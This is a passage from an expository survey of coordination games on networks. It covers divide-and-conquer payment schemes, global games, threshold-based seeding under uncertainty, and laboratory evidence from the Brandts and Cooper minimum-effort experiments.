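The permanent part can be large in networks with many poorly connected players. In the random network of 1,000 players with a mean of ten neighbours and $k=8$, about 220 players have fewer than eight neighbours. Paying each of them the full threshold would cost about 1,760 units per period, while paying only what they lack when everyone else is active would cost about 460. Starting the same network with no one active costs at least $8{,}000 - 5{,}000 = 3{,}000$ units, which is more than six periods of the smaller payments.

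After payments are reduced in this way, a payment of 1 is enough to keep reader 1's lamp on only while reader 2's is also on. If enough lamps go out by mistake, the whole row can go dark, and the coordinator has to pay the 11 units again. Reduced payments also make the low equilibrium possible again, which matters if players expect others to leave. Finally, the rule assumes that once payments stop, people will behave as if they had never been paid, which experiments with withdrawn bonuses can test.

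## Payments that leave no low-activity equilibrium

The shortfall payments in the last section suit players who can see who is active and respond. But players often have to commit before they can see this, based on what they expect others to do. For example, shops sign leases before a mall opens, and firms commit to a technical standard before they know which rivals will adopt it.

Suppose four players decide simultaneously whether to join a project. Joining costs 5 and brings a gain of 2 for each other player who joins. If all four join, each gets $6 - 5 = 1$ and nobody wants to leave, so full participation is an equilibrium without any payment. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because a player who joined alone would lose 5. It would remain an equilibrium even if a coordinator offered each player 4 to join, for a total of 16, because a lone joiner would still lose 1.

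Economists distinguish partial implementation, which makes the desired outcome one of the equilibria, from full or unique implementation, which makes it the only one. For the four players, partial implementation costs nothing.

### Divide and conquer

The coordinator can remove the low equilibrium by ranking the players and paying each enough to join if only those ranked earlier do.

| Player | Others they can count on | Payment (plus a little) | Payoff if all join |
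|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 now gains by joining, whatever the others do. Player 2 can work this out, so counts on one other participant and joins for a payment of 3. Player 3 then counts on two others, and player 4 on three. Ruling out the low-activity equilibrium with this scheme costs 9 in total.

No cheaper set of payments rules out every low-activity equilibrium. To rule out the one where nobody joins, some player must be willing to join alone, which takes a payment of more than 5. To rule out the one where only that player joins, a second player must be willing to join one other participant, which takes more than 3. Ruling out the one where only those two join takes a payment of more than 1 to a third player. Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives the general result for games with strategic complements: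 every ranking scheme works, and for any other scheme that works, some ranking scheme costs no more.

The idea comes from Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, who asked what a coordinator loses when it can't steer players to the equilibrium it prefers, and from Winter, in *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004). Winter's players are workers whose effort the employer can't see, so they receive a bonus only if their project succeeds. If effort costs $c$ and the project succeeds with probability $P(i)$ when $i$ people work, the worker in place $i$ needs a bonus of

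$$b_i = \frac{c}{P(i) - P(i-1)}.$$

In Halac's two-worker example, the project succeeds for certain if both work, with probability $\alpha$ if only one does and $\alpha^2$ if neither does. With $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, a bonus of 2 each makes it an equilibrium for both to work. To rule out the equilibrium in which both shirk, the employer has to raise one of the bonuses to 4.

The payments of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also the shortfalls that a coordinator would pay if it recruited the four players one after another. With a ranking scheme, the coordinator doesn't have to wait for each player to act before approaching the next, because the players work out the cascade in advance. In the earlier group of 100, the 20 paid players would accept the low one-at-a-time payments even if every offer went out on the same day, provided they knew all the offers and reasoned through the ranking. But the twentieth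 player must then trust that the nineteen ahead have all followed the argument, which is a demanding assumption about real people.

### Whom to rank first

The order in which the coordinator ranks players affects the total payment when players value one another's participation differently. Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, let $w_i(j)$ be player $i$'s gain from $j$'s participation. Each player's payment equals the cost of joining minus the gains from players ranked earlier, so each pair of players reduces the total by only the later player's gain. The coordinator therefore wants the player with the larger gain in each pair to come later.

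Suppose joining costs 5, Ann gains 3 if Bob joins, and Bob gains 1 if Ann does. Putting Bob first means paying him the full 5 and Ann 2, for a total of 7. Putting Ann first means paying her 5 and Bob 4, for a total of 9. Bob gets the better offer because he gains less from Ann joining than she gains from him joining.

Bernstein and Winter describe the ranking as a tournament in which Bob beats Ann if she gains more from his presence than he does from hers. If the results contain no cycles, the cheapest ranking puts every winner ahead of everyone they beat. If Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Carol and Carol beats Ann, no ranking can match all three results, and the cheapest one reverses the result with the smallest difference in gains. With many players and many cycles, finding the cheapest ranking becomes the linear ordering problem, which is NP-hard.

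Bernstein and Winter's main example is the shopping mall, where small shops gain a great deal from a famous department store, which gains little from them. They cite data on American malls in which such anchor stores occupy over 58% of the space and pay only 10% of the rent. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because an owner who could count on every shop to sign would also charge little to a store that gains little from its neighbours. The theory also predicts that the first store gets terms good enough for it to join an otherwise empty mall, but we can't tell that from shares of rent.

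If both ends of every link gain equally, every match in the tournament is a tie and every order costs the same, so a player's position in the network doesn't matter when choosing the order. For example, suppose a centre is linked to four other players, joining costs 1, and each link is worth 2 to each end. If the centre comes first, the coordinator pays it 1 and can charge each of the others 1, for a net revenue of 3. If the other four come first, the coordinator pays them 1 each and can charge the centre 7, which again leaves 3.

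*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) generalises this. Each player has a valuation, which measures how much they gain from their neighbours' activity, and an importance, which measures how much their own activity is worth to each neighbour. The best scheme ranks players by the ratio of valuation to importance, lowest first, and the ranking does not depend on the shape of the network.

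Chan's result relies on the coordinator being able to charge players as well as pay them. If it can only pay, putting the centre first costs 1 and putting the other four first costs 4. The result also changes if each friend matters less to a player who has many. *Exploiting social influence in networks* (2024) assumes this and finds that players who are more popular than their friends get better terms. In the example, the centre would then gain less from each neighbour than the neighbour gains from the centre, so the centre would go first.

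The problem is harder when the coordinator can pay only $b$ players. Raising each payment to the full cost of joining never does harm, so the best the coordinator can do is make those $b$ players certain to join. The scheme then succeeds exactly when they form a sufficient set. Choosing whom to pay therefore means finding a small sufficient set, which is as hard here as in earlier sections, even though these players reason instead of reacting. For the four players, $b$ must be at least 3, because however much the coordinator pays two of them, the other two can count on only two participants and would lose 1 by joining.

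Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024), in *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*, prove that in other games, too, it is computationally hard to find the subsidy that makes the worst equilibrium as good as possible. In one of these games, several agencies each maintain a part of a shared system, such as a stretch of road. Balcan and colleagues suggest that a planner who manages many similar systems could learn a good subsidy from a modest number of them and use it on the rest.

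### Unequal pay for equal players

In the four-player scheme, player 1 gets a payoff of 6 and player 4 gets 1, although they are identical and do the same thing. The coordinator could have reversed the order at no extra cost, so the difference is arbitrary. Winter proves that the best scheme for identical workers gives every worker a different bonus if and only if the project has increasing returns, meaning that each extra worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before.

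If the offers are public and equal, each of the four players must be offered 5, because somebody has to be willing to join alone. The total is then 20 instead of 9.

The scheme can also favour people who are already better off. In another of Halac's examples, a firm raises 20 from one investor and 10 from another. Its project succeeds with a probability of one thirtieth for each unit raised, the firm pays a return only if the project succeeds, and the safe alternative returns 10%. If the large investor comes first, that investor needs 15%, because the project would succeed two times in three without the other. The small investor then needs 10%, so the total cost is 4. If the small investor comes first, that investor needs 30% and the large one needs 10%, so the total cost is 5. The firm therefore puts the large investor first and pays that investor the higher rate.

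All of these calculations assume that players care only about their own payoffs. *Optimal Group Incentives with Social Preferences and Self-Selection* (Teyssier, 2010) presents a model in which people who dislike inequality work harder under more equal pay. If player 2 resents player 1's payment of 5, a payment of 3 may not be enough.

### Hiding the ranking

Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport found that identical players can receive equal pay if they don't know their own rank. In the example with two workers, suppose the employer offers the first a sealed bonus that is 4 or 2 with equal probability, and offers the second 2.67. Everybody knows these rules, but only the first worker sees the sealed amount.

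A worker offered a bonus of 4 works whatever the other does. A worker offered 2.67 knows there is a one-half chance that the other was offered 4, which is just enough to make working worthwhile. A worker offered 2 can therefore count on the other to work, and so works too. The expected total is 5.67, compared with 6 when both bonuses are public. The employer can lower the total to about 5.33 by spreading the uncertainty over many possible ranks, and both workers then nearly always get 2.67.

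The same construction works for the four players who join a project:

1. The coordinator draws a starting number between 1 and 1,000 and deals four consecutive numbers from there to the players in random order.
2. Each player sees only their own number and the offer that goes with it.
3. Number 1 comes with an offer of 5, number 2 with 4 and number 3 with 3. Every number from 4 to 1,000 comes with 2, and the last few with less. Each offer is a little above these amounts.

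A player with number 1 is certain to be first in the ranking and joins regardless. A player with number 2 is equally likely to be first or second, so they expect half a participant with a lower number on average. This is worth 1, so a payment of 4 is enough for them to join. From number 4 on, all four ranks are equally likely, so the player expects 1.5 participants with lower numbers, worth 3, and joins for a payment of 2.

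All four players therefore receive 2 nearly every time, for a total of 8. If the coordinator simply announced an offer of 2 to everyone, the low equilibrium would survive, because a lone joiner would lose 3. The small chance that somebody holds number 1 removes it. The weakness is that the argument is long, since a player with number 800 relies on a chain of 800 steps. A shorter list needs less reasoning but produces unequal offers more often.

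### Slightly different information

Players can also be unsure of one another without any lottery. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) assumes that each player has a slightly inaccurate private signal of how favourable conditions are for the project. Economists call such games global games.

A player whose signal shows excellent conditions joins whatever the others do. A player with a slightly worse signal knows that others may well have seen excellent conditions, and so joins too, and the same reasoning extends to progressively worse signals. A matching argument starts from terrible conditions, where players stay out whatever the others do, and works upwards. The two arguments meet at a cut-off, so the game has a single equilibrium even when the signals are almost exact.

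In their two-player version, the project pays player $i$ a benefit $b_i$ only if both join, and joining costs $c_i$ after any subsidy. Player $i$ joins if the other is likely enough to join, with a probability of at least $p_i = c_i/b_i$. The players coordinate on joining if

$$p_1 + p_2 \leq 1.$$

Suppose both costs are 5 and the benefits are 6 and 8. The cost-to-benefit ratios then sum to 1.46 and the project fails. The coordinator can bring the sum down to 1 by paying 2.75 to the player with the benefit of 6, or 3.67 to the other. Without the uncertainty, the coordinator would have to pay one player the full 5. The cheaper plan pays the player who benefits less from success, because the other responds more strongly when their partner becomes more likely to join. With many players, Sákovics and Steiner recommend subsidising those whose participation strongly affects others' incentives but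 who are not very sensitive to what others do.

Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, also uses a global game but gives every player a partial subsidy, with identical players receiving the same amount. In the two-player example, each gets $c_i - b_i/2$, or 2 and 1. The total of 3 is slightly more than the 2.75 that Sákovics and Steiner's plan costs. Heijmans attributes the disagreement to what the planner knows. Sákovics and Steiner's planner already knows that joining is efficient. Heijmans's planner has to set subsidies before learning whether the project is worth joining, as when a government backs one of several untested technologies, and wants all players to use the same cut-off for joining. A subsidy large enough to make joining certain could lock players into the wrong choice.

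For four identical players, this approach gives the same answer as the numbered lottery. A player exactly at the cut-off thinks it equally likely that zero, one, two or three others will participate, so expects a gain of 3 and needs a subsidy of 2. But Heijmans's result requires everybody to know all the subsidies, while the lottery requires players not to know one another's.

Chan studies how pessimistic a coordinator must be for divide and conquer to be worthwhile, and the total of 8 appears there too. A coordinator might expect players to settle on the state with the highest potential, as players who rarely make mistakes do under log-linear learning. The potential is zero when nobody joins. When all four join, it is 12 for the six pairs, minus 20 for the costs, plus the payments, so the payments must again add up to 8. Divide and conquer also costs 8 if the coordinator can charge player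 4 the 1 that this player would be willing to pay. Chan proves that such a scheme is optimal for any coordinator who is at least as pessimistic as one who expects the highest-potential state, so only a more optimistic coordinator might spend less.

### Commitment and secrecy

A ranking scheme works only if players know what the others were offered and believe that the coordinator will pay. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when offers are public, but not when offers are private and a player who receives an unexpected offer still assumes that everyone else received the expected one.

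The four-player case suggests why. If everybody expects the project to fill, player 1 would join for nothing, so the coordinator gains by secretly cutting that player's payment from 5 to zero. Player 2 can foresee the cut and then has no reason to count on player 1. The numbered lottery avoids this problem only if the coordinator is bound by its published rules. The coordinator keeps the draw secret but must not be able to change the odds or the offers afterwards.

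A coordinator with that much credibility may have a cheaper option. It could promise each participant slightly more than is needed to make up for missing partners, which is 5 for a lone joiner, 3 each if two join, 1 each if three join, and nothing if all four do. Joining is then every player's best choice whatever the others do, so all four join and the coordinator pays almost nothing. It needs a reserve of only about 6, for the case in which exactly two players join. Chan notes that a coordinator whose offers can depend on others' actions easily gets a unique equilibrium in most such models.

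Unconditional payments are still worth studying. Bernstein and Winter report that contract data on more than 2,500 stores in 35 large American malls contain no evidence of such conditions, and suggest that complexity may be one reason. A guarantee also exposes the coordinator to bad luck, because whenever two of the four drop out for reasons of their own, the coordinator must pay 3 to each of the others.

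Sometimes the coordinator can't make an offer to an important player, such as a foreign competitor. *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) shows that this can create several equilibria in games that would otherwise have only one. To remove the low-activity equilibria, the coordinator must pay extra to the player it can reach, to make up for what that player would have gained in those equilibria.

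### Whether key players are worth subsidising

The costs so far assume that players decide at once. In slides from a 2024 lecture, Winter notes that it is cheaper to pay workers who move in sequence and can see earlier choices. In the example with two workers, suppose the second sees whether the first has worked. The second still needs a bonus of 2, but the first now needs only 1.33, because shirking would lead the second to shirk as well. The total of 3.33 is below even the 4 needed to make joint effort one possible equilibrium when both decide at once.

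Pan (2024), in *On the Equivalence of Synchronous Coordination Game and Asynchronous Coordination Design*, goes further, arguing that subsidising key players may gain a planner little. In Pan's game, players can publicly and irrevocably commit to joining over several rounds. Four rounds are enough for all four players to join without payment, even in the worst equilibrium Pan considers. Pan counts only equilibria in which more commitment by some players never leads others to commit less. Once three players have committed, the fourth gains by joining. With two committed and two rounds left, either of the others can commit and rely on the last to follow. By the same reasoning, a player can commit before anyone else has and expect the other three to follow.

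Pan proves that subsidising one player saves at most one round. A player whose commitment is crucial already knows that it is and has a reason to commit unpaid, so the subsidy mostly pays for a commitment the player would have made anyway.

How much this matters depends on how long a round takes. If everyone in a large group needs 30 others to be active, the group needs 31 rounds, and 20 subsidies would cut that to 11. If each round takes a year, that saves 20 years. The argument also assumes that players can't back out and that they reason through all the remaining rounds. If everyone has to decide at the same time, there are no rounds, and the low-activity equilibrium remains until somebody pays to remove it.

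Pan also gives an exception, since a subsidy that hardly speeds up the whole network can speed up part of it a great deal. In one example, nine players each join only if all their neighbours do. Players 1 to 4 are all neighbours of one another, and players 5 to 9 each have player 1 as their only neighbour. Without a subsidy, players 5 to 9 need four rounds, because they must wait for the first four to coordinate. If the planner subsidises player 1, they need only one round. Pan finds no general bound on such local gains, and shows that computing the number of rounds is NP-hard for most games, so a planner has to work out the value of each subsidy case by case.

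## Choosing when the network or the thresholds are uncertain

Most methods for choosing players start from a complete list of links and everyone's threshold, but a coordinator rarely has either. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in an early draft of *Just a Few Seeds More*, cite an estimate that surveying the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months. Luqman and Jaleel's live scheme needs only local information, but it relies on players who often make mistakes. A sample survey is a cheaper source of information. It asks people how many contacts they have and how many of those contacts would have to join before they would join themselves.

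### Seeding from counts of contacts and thresholds

*Optimal Seeding in Large-Scale Super-Modular Network Games* (Messina, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies a coordinator who knows only the share $p_w$ of players of each type $w$. Players of type $w$ observe $d_w$ others, are observed by $a_w$ others, need $r_w$ active contacts before they join, and all cost the same to seed. The coordinator seeks the cheapest set of seeds, held active, that leaves at least a target share of players active in every equilibrium. Since the smallest equilibrium has the fewest active players, the coordinator only has to check the cascade that starts with only the seeds active.

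To predict that cascade without a map, they treat the links as random. Let $z$ be the share of links that point to active players. Someone who observes $d$ others then has at least $r$ active contacts with probability

$$B(d,r,z) = \sum_{u=r}^{d} \binom{d}{u} z^u (1-z)^{d-u}.$$

Players with a large audience matter more in the next round, so each type counts in proportion to $a_w$ divided by the average, $\bar a$:

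$$z(t+1) = \phi(z(t)), \qquad \phi(z) = \sum_w p_w \frac{a_w}{\bar a}\, B(d_w, r_w, z).$$

This is Granovetter's recursion applied to links instead of people. Activity rises from zero until the curve $\phi(z)$ meets the 45-degree line. Messina and colleagues prove that, for random networks with the given types, the probability of meeting the target approaches one as the network grows, provided the curve stays above the line up to the target.

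Suppose everybody observes four others and becomes active if at least two of them are. If the coordinator seeds a share $s$ at random and a share $z$ is active in one round, the share active in the next is $s + (1-s)(6z^2 - 8z^3 + 3z^4)$. This exceeds $z$ for every $z$ below 1 when $s$ is greater than 13/256, or 5.08%. With 5% seeded, activity stops at 9.6%. With 5.1% it reaches everyone, but only after more than a hundred rounds, because in many of them the active share barely grows. With 6% it takes about 20 rounds.

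When types differ, the coordinator also has to decide how many of each to seed. If $s_w$ is the share of all players who are of type $w$ and get seeded, the new curve is

$$\phi(z) + \sum_w s_w \frac{a_w}{\bar a}\big(1 - B(d_w, r_w, z)\big).$$

The last bracket is the chance that the player would not have joined anyway by that stage. The whole expression is linear in the shares $s_w$, so the cheapest plan is the solution of a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly:

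1. Estimate the share of each type.
2. Divide the range of $z$, from zero to the target, into $N$ equal steps.
3. Find the cheapest shares $s_w$ for which the new curve is at least $z + \Delta$ at every step, where $\Delta$ is a small margin.
4. Seed those shares, picking the individuals within each type at random.

The size of the problem depends on the number of types and steps, so a network of a million players is no harder to solve than one of a thousand.

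The margin $\Delta$ keeps the curve from dipping below the line between two steps. The margin that Messina and colleagues prove safe grows like $2^{d}$, where $d$ is the largest number of contacts anyone has, so a single player with 100 contacts makes it useless on any grid a computer could handle. But the slope of $B(d,r,z)$ is never more than $d$, so a margin of $K/(2N)$ is enough, where $K$ is the average of $d_w$ weighted by audience. With $K=100$ and $N=10{,}000$ steps, this margin is 0.005.

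The margin also protects the plan against survey errors that lower the curve by less than $\Delta$. In the example, if one player in a hundred needs three active contacts instead of two, the share that must be seeded rises from 5.08% to 5.14%, and a plan to seed 5.1% fails. With a margin of 0.01, the plan would have seeded about 6.2%.

Messina and colleagues tested the method on a network from the review site Epinions, with 26,588 players and 100,120 links. Each player's threshold was set at random to a quarter, a half or three quarters of their contacts. The plan used only the statistics and aimed for 90% of players to become active. Nearly everybody in the real network did, although the theorem doesn't cover that network. The test was fairly easy, since thresholds were rounded down, so anyone with a single contact became active unprompted. The paper does not give the number of seeds or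 compare it with the number needed by a planner who knows the whole network.

The theorem also assumes that links run one way, as when people follow strangers online. Friendships are mutual, and a friend who is waiting for you to join can't be one of the reasons you join. In the example, this leaves each friend with three useful contacts instead of four, and the necessary share of random seeds rises from 5.1% to 11.1%. When links are mutual, a coordinator should therefore count one fewer contact for each player in the recursion for $z$, which leaves the problem linear.

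### Lowering thresholds instead of seeding

*Optimal Interventions on the Linear Threshold Model in Large-Scale Networks* (Cianfanelli, Messina and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to partial payments. For each type, the coordinator chooses what share of players have their threshold lowered by one, by two, and so on until the threshold reaches zero. Lowering a threshold from $r$ to $r-h$ raises the curve at $z$ in proportion to $B(d,r-h,z) - B(d,r,z)$, so the constraint is still linear. Seeding is the special case in which any reduction costs as much as a full one.

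Partial payments are cheaper than seeding when a cascade starts by itself but stalls later. Suppose 100 players all observe one another, 30 always join and 70 wait until 40% of the others are active. Seeding ten of the 70 costs 0.4 each, or 4 in all. Lowering ten thresholds from 40% to 30% costs 1 in all, and those ten join as soon as the first 30 have. Seeding costs more because it also raises participation at low activity levels, where the cascade would proceed without subsidies.

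On the Epinions network, with thresholds of half a player's contacts, both the seeding plan and the part-payment plan reached the target. Seeding was faster and cost more, though Cianfanelli and colleagues don't say how much more. They require a margin of 0.05 up to the point where 90% activity is certain. If some players have only one contact, that point is $z = 0.987$, where the curve would have to reach 1.037. A share can't exceed 1, so the margin has to shrink near full activity.

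They also tried the power-grid network that Cordasco and colleagues had used, with a target of 70%. Over ten random draws of the thresholds, their plan cost about 25% less than Cordasco and colleagues' method, even though their plan ignores who is linked to whom and the other method uses the full map. Some of the saving may come from leaving players out, since Cordasco and colleagues' method brings in everybody.

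### Preparing for the worst equilibrium

Sometimes the coordinator knows the network but not the payoffs or which equilibrium will follow. Wang (2024, *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*) considers a planner who can treat a limited number of people, for example by inviting them to an information meeting. Everyone then decides at the same time whether to take part. Each person has a reason for or against joining that the others can't see, so people respond to how likely they think their neighbours are to join.

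If one set of invitations could lead to either 30% or 90% participation and another leads to 60% for certain, Wang's planner chooses the second. The method is:

1. Estimate the payoffs from past data on who received treatment and who took part.
2. For a proposed set of people to treat, set everyone's chance of taking part to zero and update the chances repeatedly until they stop rising. This gives the smallest equilibrium.
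3. Add people one at a time, each time choosing whoever raises participation in that equilibrium most.

Wang bounds the loss compared with the best possible choice. The part due to estimation shrinks in proportion to $\log(n)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people in the past data, so going from 1,000 people to 100,000 cuts it about sixfold. The part due to the greedy search is harder to pin down. When treatment helps both the person treated and their neighbours, greedy selection achieves at least

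$$\frac{1}{\xi}\big(1 - e^{-\xi\gamma}\big)$$

of the best value. Here $\gamma$ is 1 if the objective is submodular and falls towards zero as players become useful only in combination, and $\xi$ measures how far marginal contributions can shrink as the set grows. With both equal to 1 the guarantee is the familiar 63%, but with $\gamma = 0.2$ it is 18%. Wang proves that both lie strictly between 0 and 1 and doesn't compute them. The private reasons are what keep $\gamma$ above zero, since every invitation makes somebody slightly more likely to join. With fixed, known thresholds, the first few invitations may change nothing, and the guarantee disappears.

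Wang applied the method to a microfinance programme in 43 villages in Karnataka, India. The lender had invited teachers, shopkeepers and leaders of self-help groups to hear about its loans. In the 16 villages where the estimates showed strategic complements, choosing the same number of households with Wang's method instead raised predicted take-up in the worst equilibrium by 20% to 270%, with an average of 116%. Predicted take-up rose from 4% to 13% in one village and from 24% to 28% in another.

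These gains are the model's predictions, and nobody has tried the new invitations. The data come from villages where the lender invited prominent people, so the model has to extrapolate to kinds of households that were seldom invited. In one village it predicts 48% take-up under the lender's own rule, but 19% of households joined. Under that rule, only four of the 16 villages had more than one equilibrium, and the largest difference between the best and the worst was six percentage points. Most of the predicted gain therefore comes from inviting different households rather than from guarding against a bad equilibrium.

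### Random seeds when one contact is enough

A coordinator could also seed a few more people at random instead of mapping the network. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) study the independent cascade model of word of mouth, in which one contact can be enough to spread the word. They find that either random seeding with a few extra people reaches more people than the best-chosen seeds, or even the best-chosen seeds don't reach many.

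The 2018 draft explains why with a star, in which one central person is linked to many others and each message gets through half the time. Seeding the centre informs half the network on average. A single random seed is almost certainly an outer person, who reaches the centre half the time, so it informs about a quarter. With six random seeds, the centre fails to hear only one time in 64, and the message reaches 98% as many people as it does when the centre is seeded. Well-connected people are likely to hear the message because many others can tell them.

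The draft compares random seeding with a planner who knows the whole network and also foresees which messages will get through. In a wide range of settings, the extra seeds that random seeding needs to match this planner are a vanishing share of the network. But if the message has only a fixed number of rounds to spread, random seeding may need several times as many seeds, a multiple that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the network's size. In simulations based on the same Indian villages, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones, and on networks of Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones. At those rates, the survey would be worth doing only if it cost less than one extra seed per village.

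### When players need several contacts

Akbarpour and colleagues warn in their draft that random seeding does poorly when people need several informed neighbours. Scattered seeds can give many people one active neighbour without giving anyone two. On a ring where each player is linked to the nearest four and needs two active neighbours, two adjacent seeds convert everyone, whatever the ring's length. Random seeds work only if two of them land within four places of each other. For a 95% chance of that, a ring of 1,000 needs about 27 random seeds and a ring of a million about 870. If each player needed only one active neighbour, a single seed anywhere would convert everyone.

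Random seeding works better on random graphs, at least when they are dense. *Thresholds for contagious sets in random graphs* (2016) identifies how dense such a graph must be for some set of $r$ seeds to convert everybody, when each player needs $r$ active neighbours. *Large deviations for subcritical bootstrap percolation on the random graph* (2017) shows that, near that density, random seeding takes at least about $\frac{r}{r-1}\ln n$ seeds in a network of $n$ players. In a network of a million players who have about 135 contacts each and need two active neighbours, that is about 28 random seeds, compared with two chosen ones. The number of extra seeds needed grows without limit as the network grows, but 26 more in a million is still cheaper than a survey.

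Sparser networks need many more random seeds. With an average of ten contacts and a threshold of three, the necessary share, calculated from the recursion for mutual links, is 3.8%, or 38,000 in a million. *Complex Contagions in Kleinberg's Small World Model* (2014) reviews similar results for several kinds of random network, where the number of random seeds needed grows with the network and is often a constant share of it. Clusters further widen the gap between random and network-guided seeding. According to the 2018 draft, Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, show that random seeding needs many extra seeds to match network-guided seeding when players have thresholds. Their approach divides a network into groups whose members behave alike in every equilibrium.

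The best choice of seeds can also depend on how often people adopt below their threshold. Simulations in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) compared seeding a person and some of their neighbours with seeding the same number of people at random. On clustered networks, random seeding did worse when people rarely adopted below their threshold and better when they often did. On random networks, random seeding did slightly better throughout.

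The case for mapping the network is strongest where links are clustered and thresholds are firm. But a map may help little without estimates of the thresholds. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) tests a seeding rule designed for spread that depends on thresholds. The rule did no better than random choice in almost every set-up until it used estimated thresholds, and then it beat all the other rules.

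### How much margin to leave

*Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasts of spread can fall far short of the truth even when the survey of the network misses almost no links. Small errors in thresholds are just as serious. In the earlier group of 100, ten always join, 50 wait for 30% activity and 40 wait for 60%. Paying 20 of the most reluctant was enough to get everyone to join. The table shows what happens if the threshold estimates are slightly off.

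| What is actually true | Active after 20 payments | Payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is right | 100 | 20 |
| One of the ten who always join really waits for 30% | 29 | 21 |
| The 50 wait for 31% | 30 | 21 |
| The 50 wait for 35% | 30 | 25 |

An error of one percentage point leaves 70 people inactive, and one person in the wrong group leaves 71.

The coordinator can use the threshold-distribution formula to work out how many extra players to pay. Suppose no true threshold is more than $\delta$ above its estimate. Then the share of people willing to join at $z$ is at least the share the estimate gives at $z - \delta$, so the largest gap grows by at most $\delta$. Paying $\delta n$ more players covers this, up to rounding. To be safe against any errors of up to five points, the coordinator of the 100 should pay 25 players rather than 20. If the estimate was right, five of the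 payments were unnecessary, but that loss is small compared with ending up 70 participants short.

Sampling introduces a different error, in the shares themselves. If $m$ people are interviewed at random from a large population, there is a 95% chance that the true distribution is nowhere more than about $1.22/\sqrt{m}$ below the sample distribution. This margin is 6.1 percentage points for 400 interviews and 3.1 for 1,600. In a population of 10,000 where everyone observes everyone, the extra 1,200 interviews would save about 300 payments.

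The coordinator may also know what share of people belongs to each group but not who belongs to which. Some payments then go to people who would have joined anyway. Among the 100 people, twenty random payments bring everyone in about one time in ten. The chance rises to 83% with 23 payments, 94% with 24 and 99% with 25. Not knowing who is reluctant therefore requires about five extra payments, the same as a five-point error in the thresholds.

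If players respond to what they see, the coordinator can hold the margin in reserve and spend it only if activity stalls. Suppose the 50 actually wait for 31%. The coordinator pays 20 people, sees activity stop at 30, and pays one more, and then everybody joins. This works only if the first 20 stay active in the meantime. If all the players must decide at once, the coordinator can't see the stall in time and has to pay for the margin at the start.

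## What laboratory and field trials found

The earlier calculations of how many players to pay, and how much, depend on assumptions about how people respond to one another. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they know that the game has both a low and a high equilibrium. Field trials use real networks and real decisions, but it is much harder to tell whether a second equilibrium exists.

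### A bonus for the whole group

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, had students in Barcelona and Cleveland play the employees of a firm in fixed groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every employee chose an effort $E_i$ of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

$$200 - 5E_i + B \min_j E_j,$$

where $B$ is a bonus rate set by the experimenters. Only the lowest effort in the group counts towards the bonus, as on an assembly line whose slowest worker sets the pace. If all four choose the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone, so each of the five levels is an equilibrium. Since each player needs all the others, this is an especially demanding kind of participation game.

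The bonus rate was 6 for the first ten rounds. By round 10, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 groups. The experimenters then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 groups and left it at 6 in the other ten. In those ten, average effort jumped briefly when play restarted, but the average of the groups' lowest efforts didn't change.

Of the groups that got a higher rate, 38 had been at zero. By round 20, all four employees were choosing 40 in 15 of these groups, 11 groups were still at zero, and the other 12 had risen part of the way. A larger bonus did not work better. All four employees reached 40 in seven of the 24 groups with a rate of 14, and in eight of the 14 groups with a rate of 8 or 10. Brandts and Cooper have no firm explanation for why the largest bonus did poorly.

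None of these bonuses would have worked if the employees had best-responded to the previous round. An employee who raises effort from 0 to 10 while somebody else stays at 0 loses 50 at any bonus rate. Raising effort pays only if all the others do the same, so at a rate of 6 the employee must think each of the other three is about 94% likely to follow. At 14, about 71% is enough. Yet nearly everyone moved off zero in the first round after the increase. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the announcement mattered more than the money, because it gave all four a reason to expect the others to move at the same moment.

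They also tested whether models of imperfect players could have predicted this. They fitted a noisy-choice model, which uses the same kind of choice rule as log-linear learning, to the first ten rounds, and it predicted a much smaller rise than occurred. A learning model that included some forward-looking players predicted a jump in round 11 and a collapse from round 12, but effort in the real groups kept rising. Simulations with such players may therefore underestimate how readily people move together after a public change. However, the groups were small and employees could see everyone's effort. In a related experiment where employees saw only the lowest effort, far fewer groups recovered.

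The firm earns $100 + (60 - 4B)\min_j E_j$, where $B$ is the bonus rate. With everyone's effort at 40, it earns 260 at a rate of 14 and 1,540 at a rate of 6, so it gains a lot if effort lasts after the bonus is cut.

In ten groups, the bonus rate rose from 6 to 14 and then returned to 6. Eight of these groups had a minimum effort above zero before the cut. Of those eight, two kept their minimum effort at 40 throughout, two dipped and recovered, and four settled at a lower level. Average effort across the ten groups remained significantly higher than before the increase. When the rate fell only from 14 to 10, average minimum effort rose.

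The condition for ending payments, that nobody wants to leave while the others stay, explains only part of this. At a rate of 6, an employee in a group where everybody chooses 40 earns 240 and would earn 200 by dropping to zero. But if one of the others drops to zero first, everybody who stays at 40 earns nothing in that round. An employee who doubts the others may therefore cut effort, even though 40 is the best response if they all stay. In the two groups that recovered, the employees who hadn't cut their effort kept it up until the others returned, while in the four that didn't, at least one of these employees cut effort in response.

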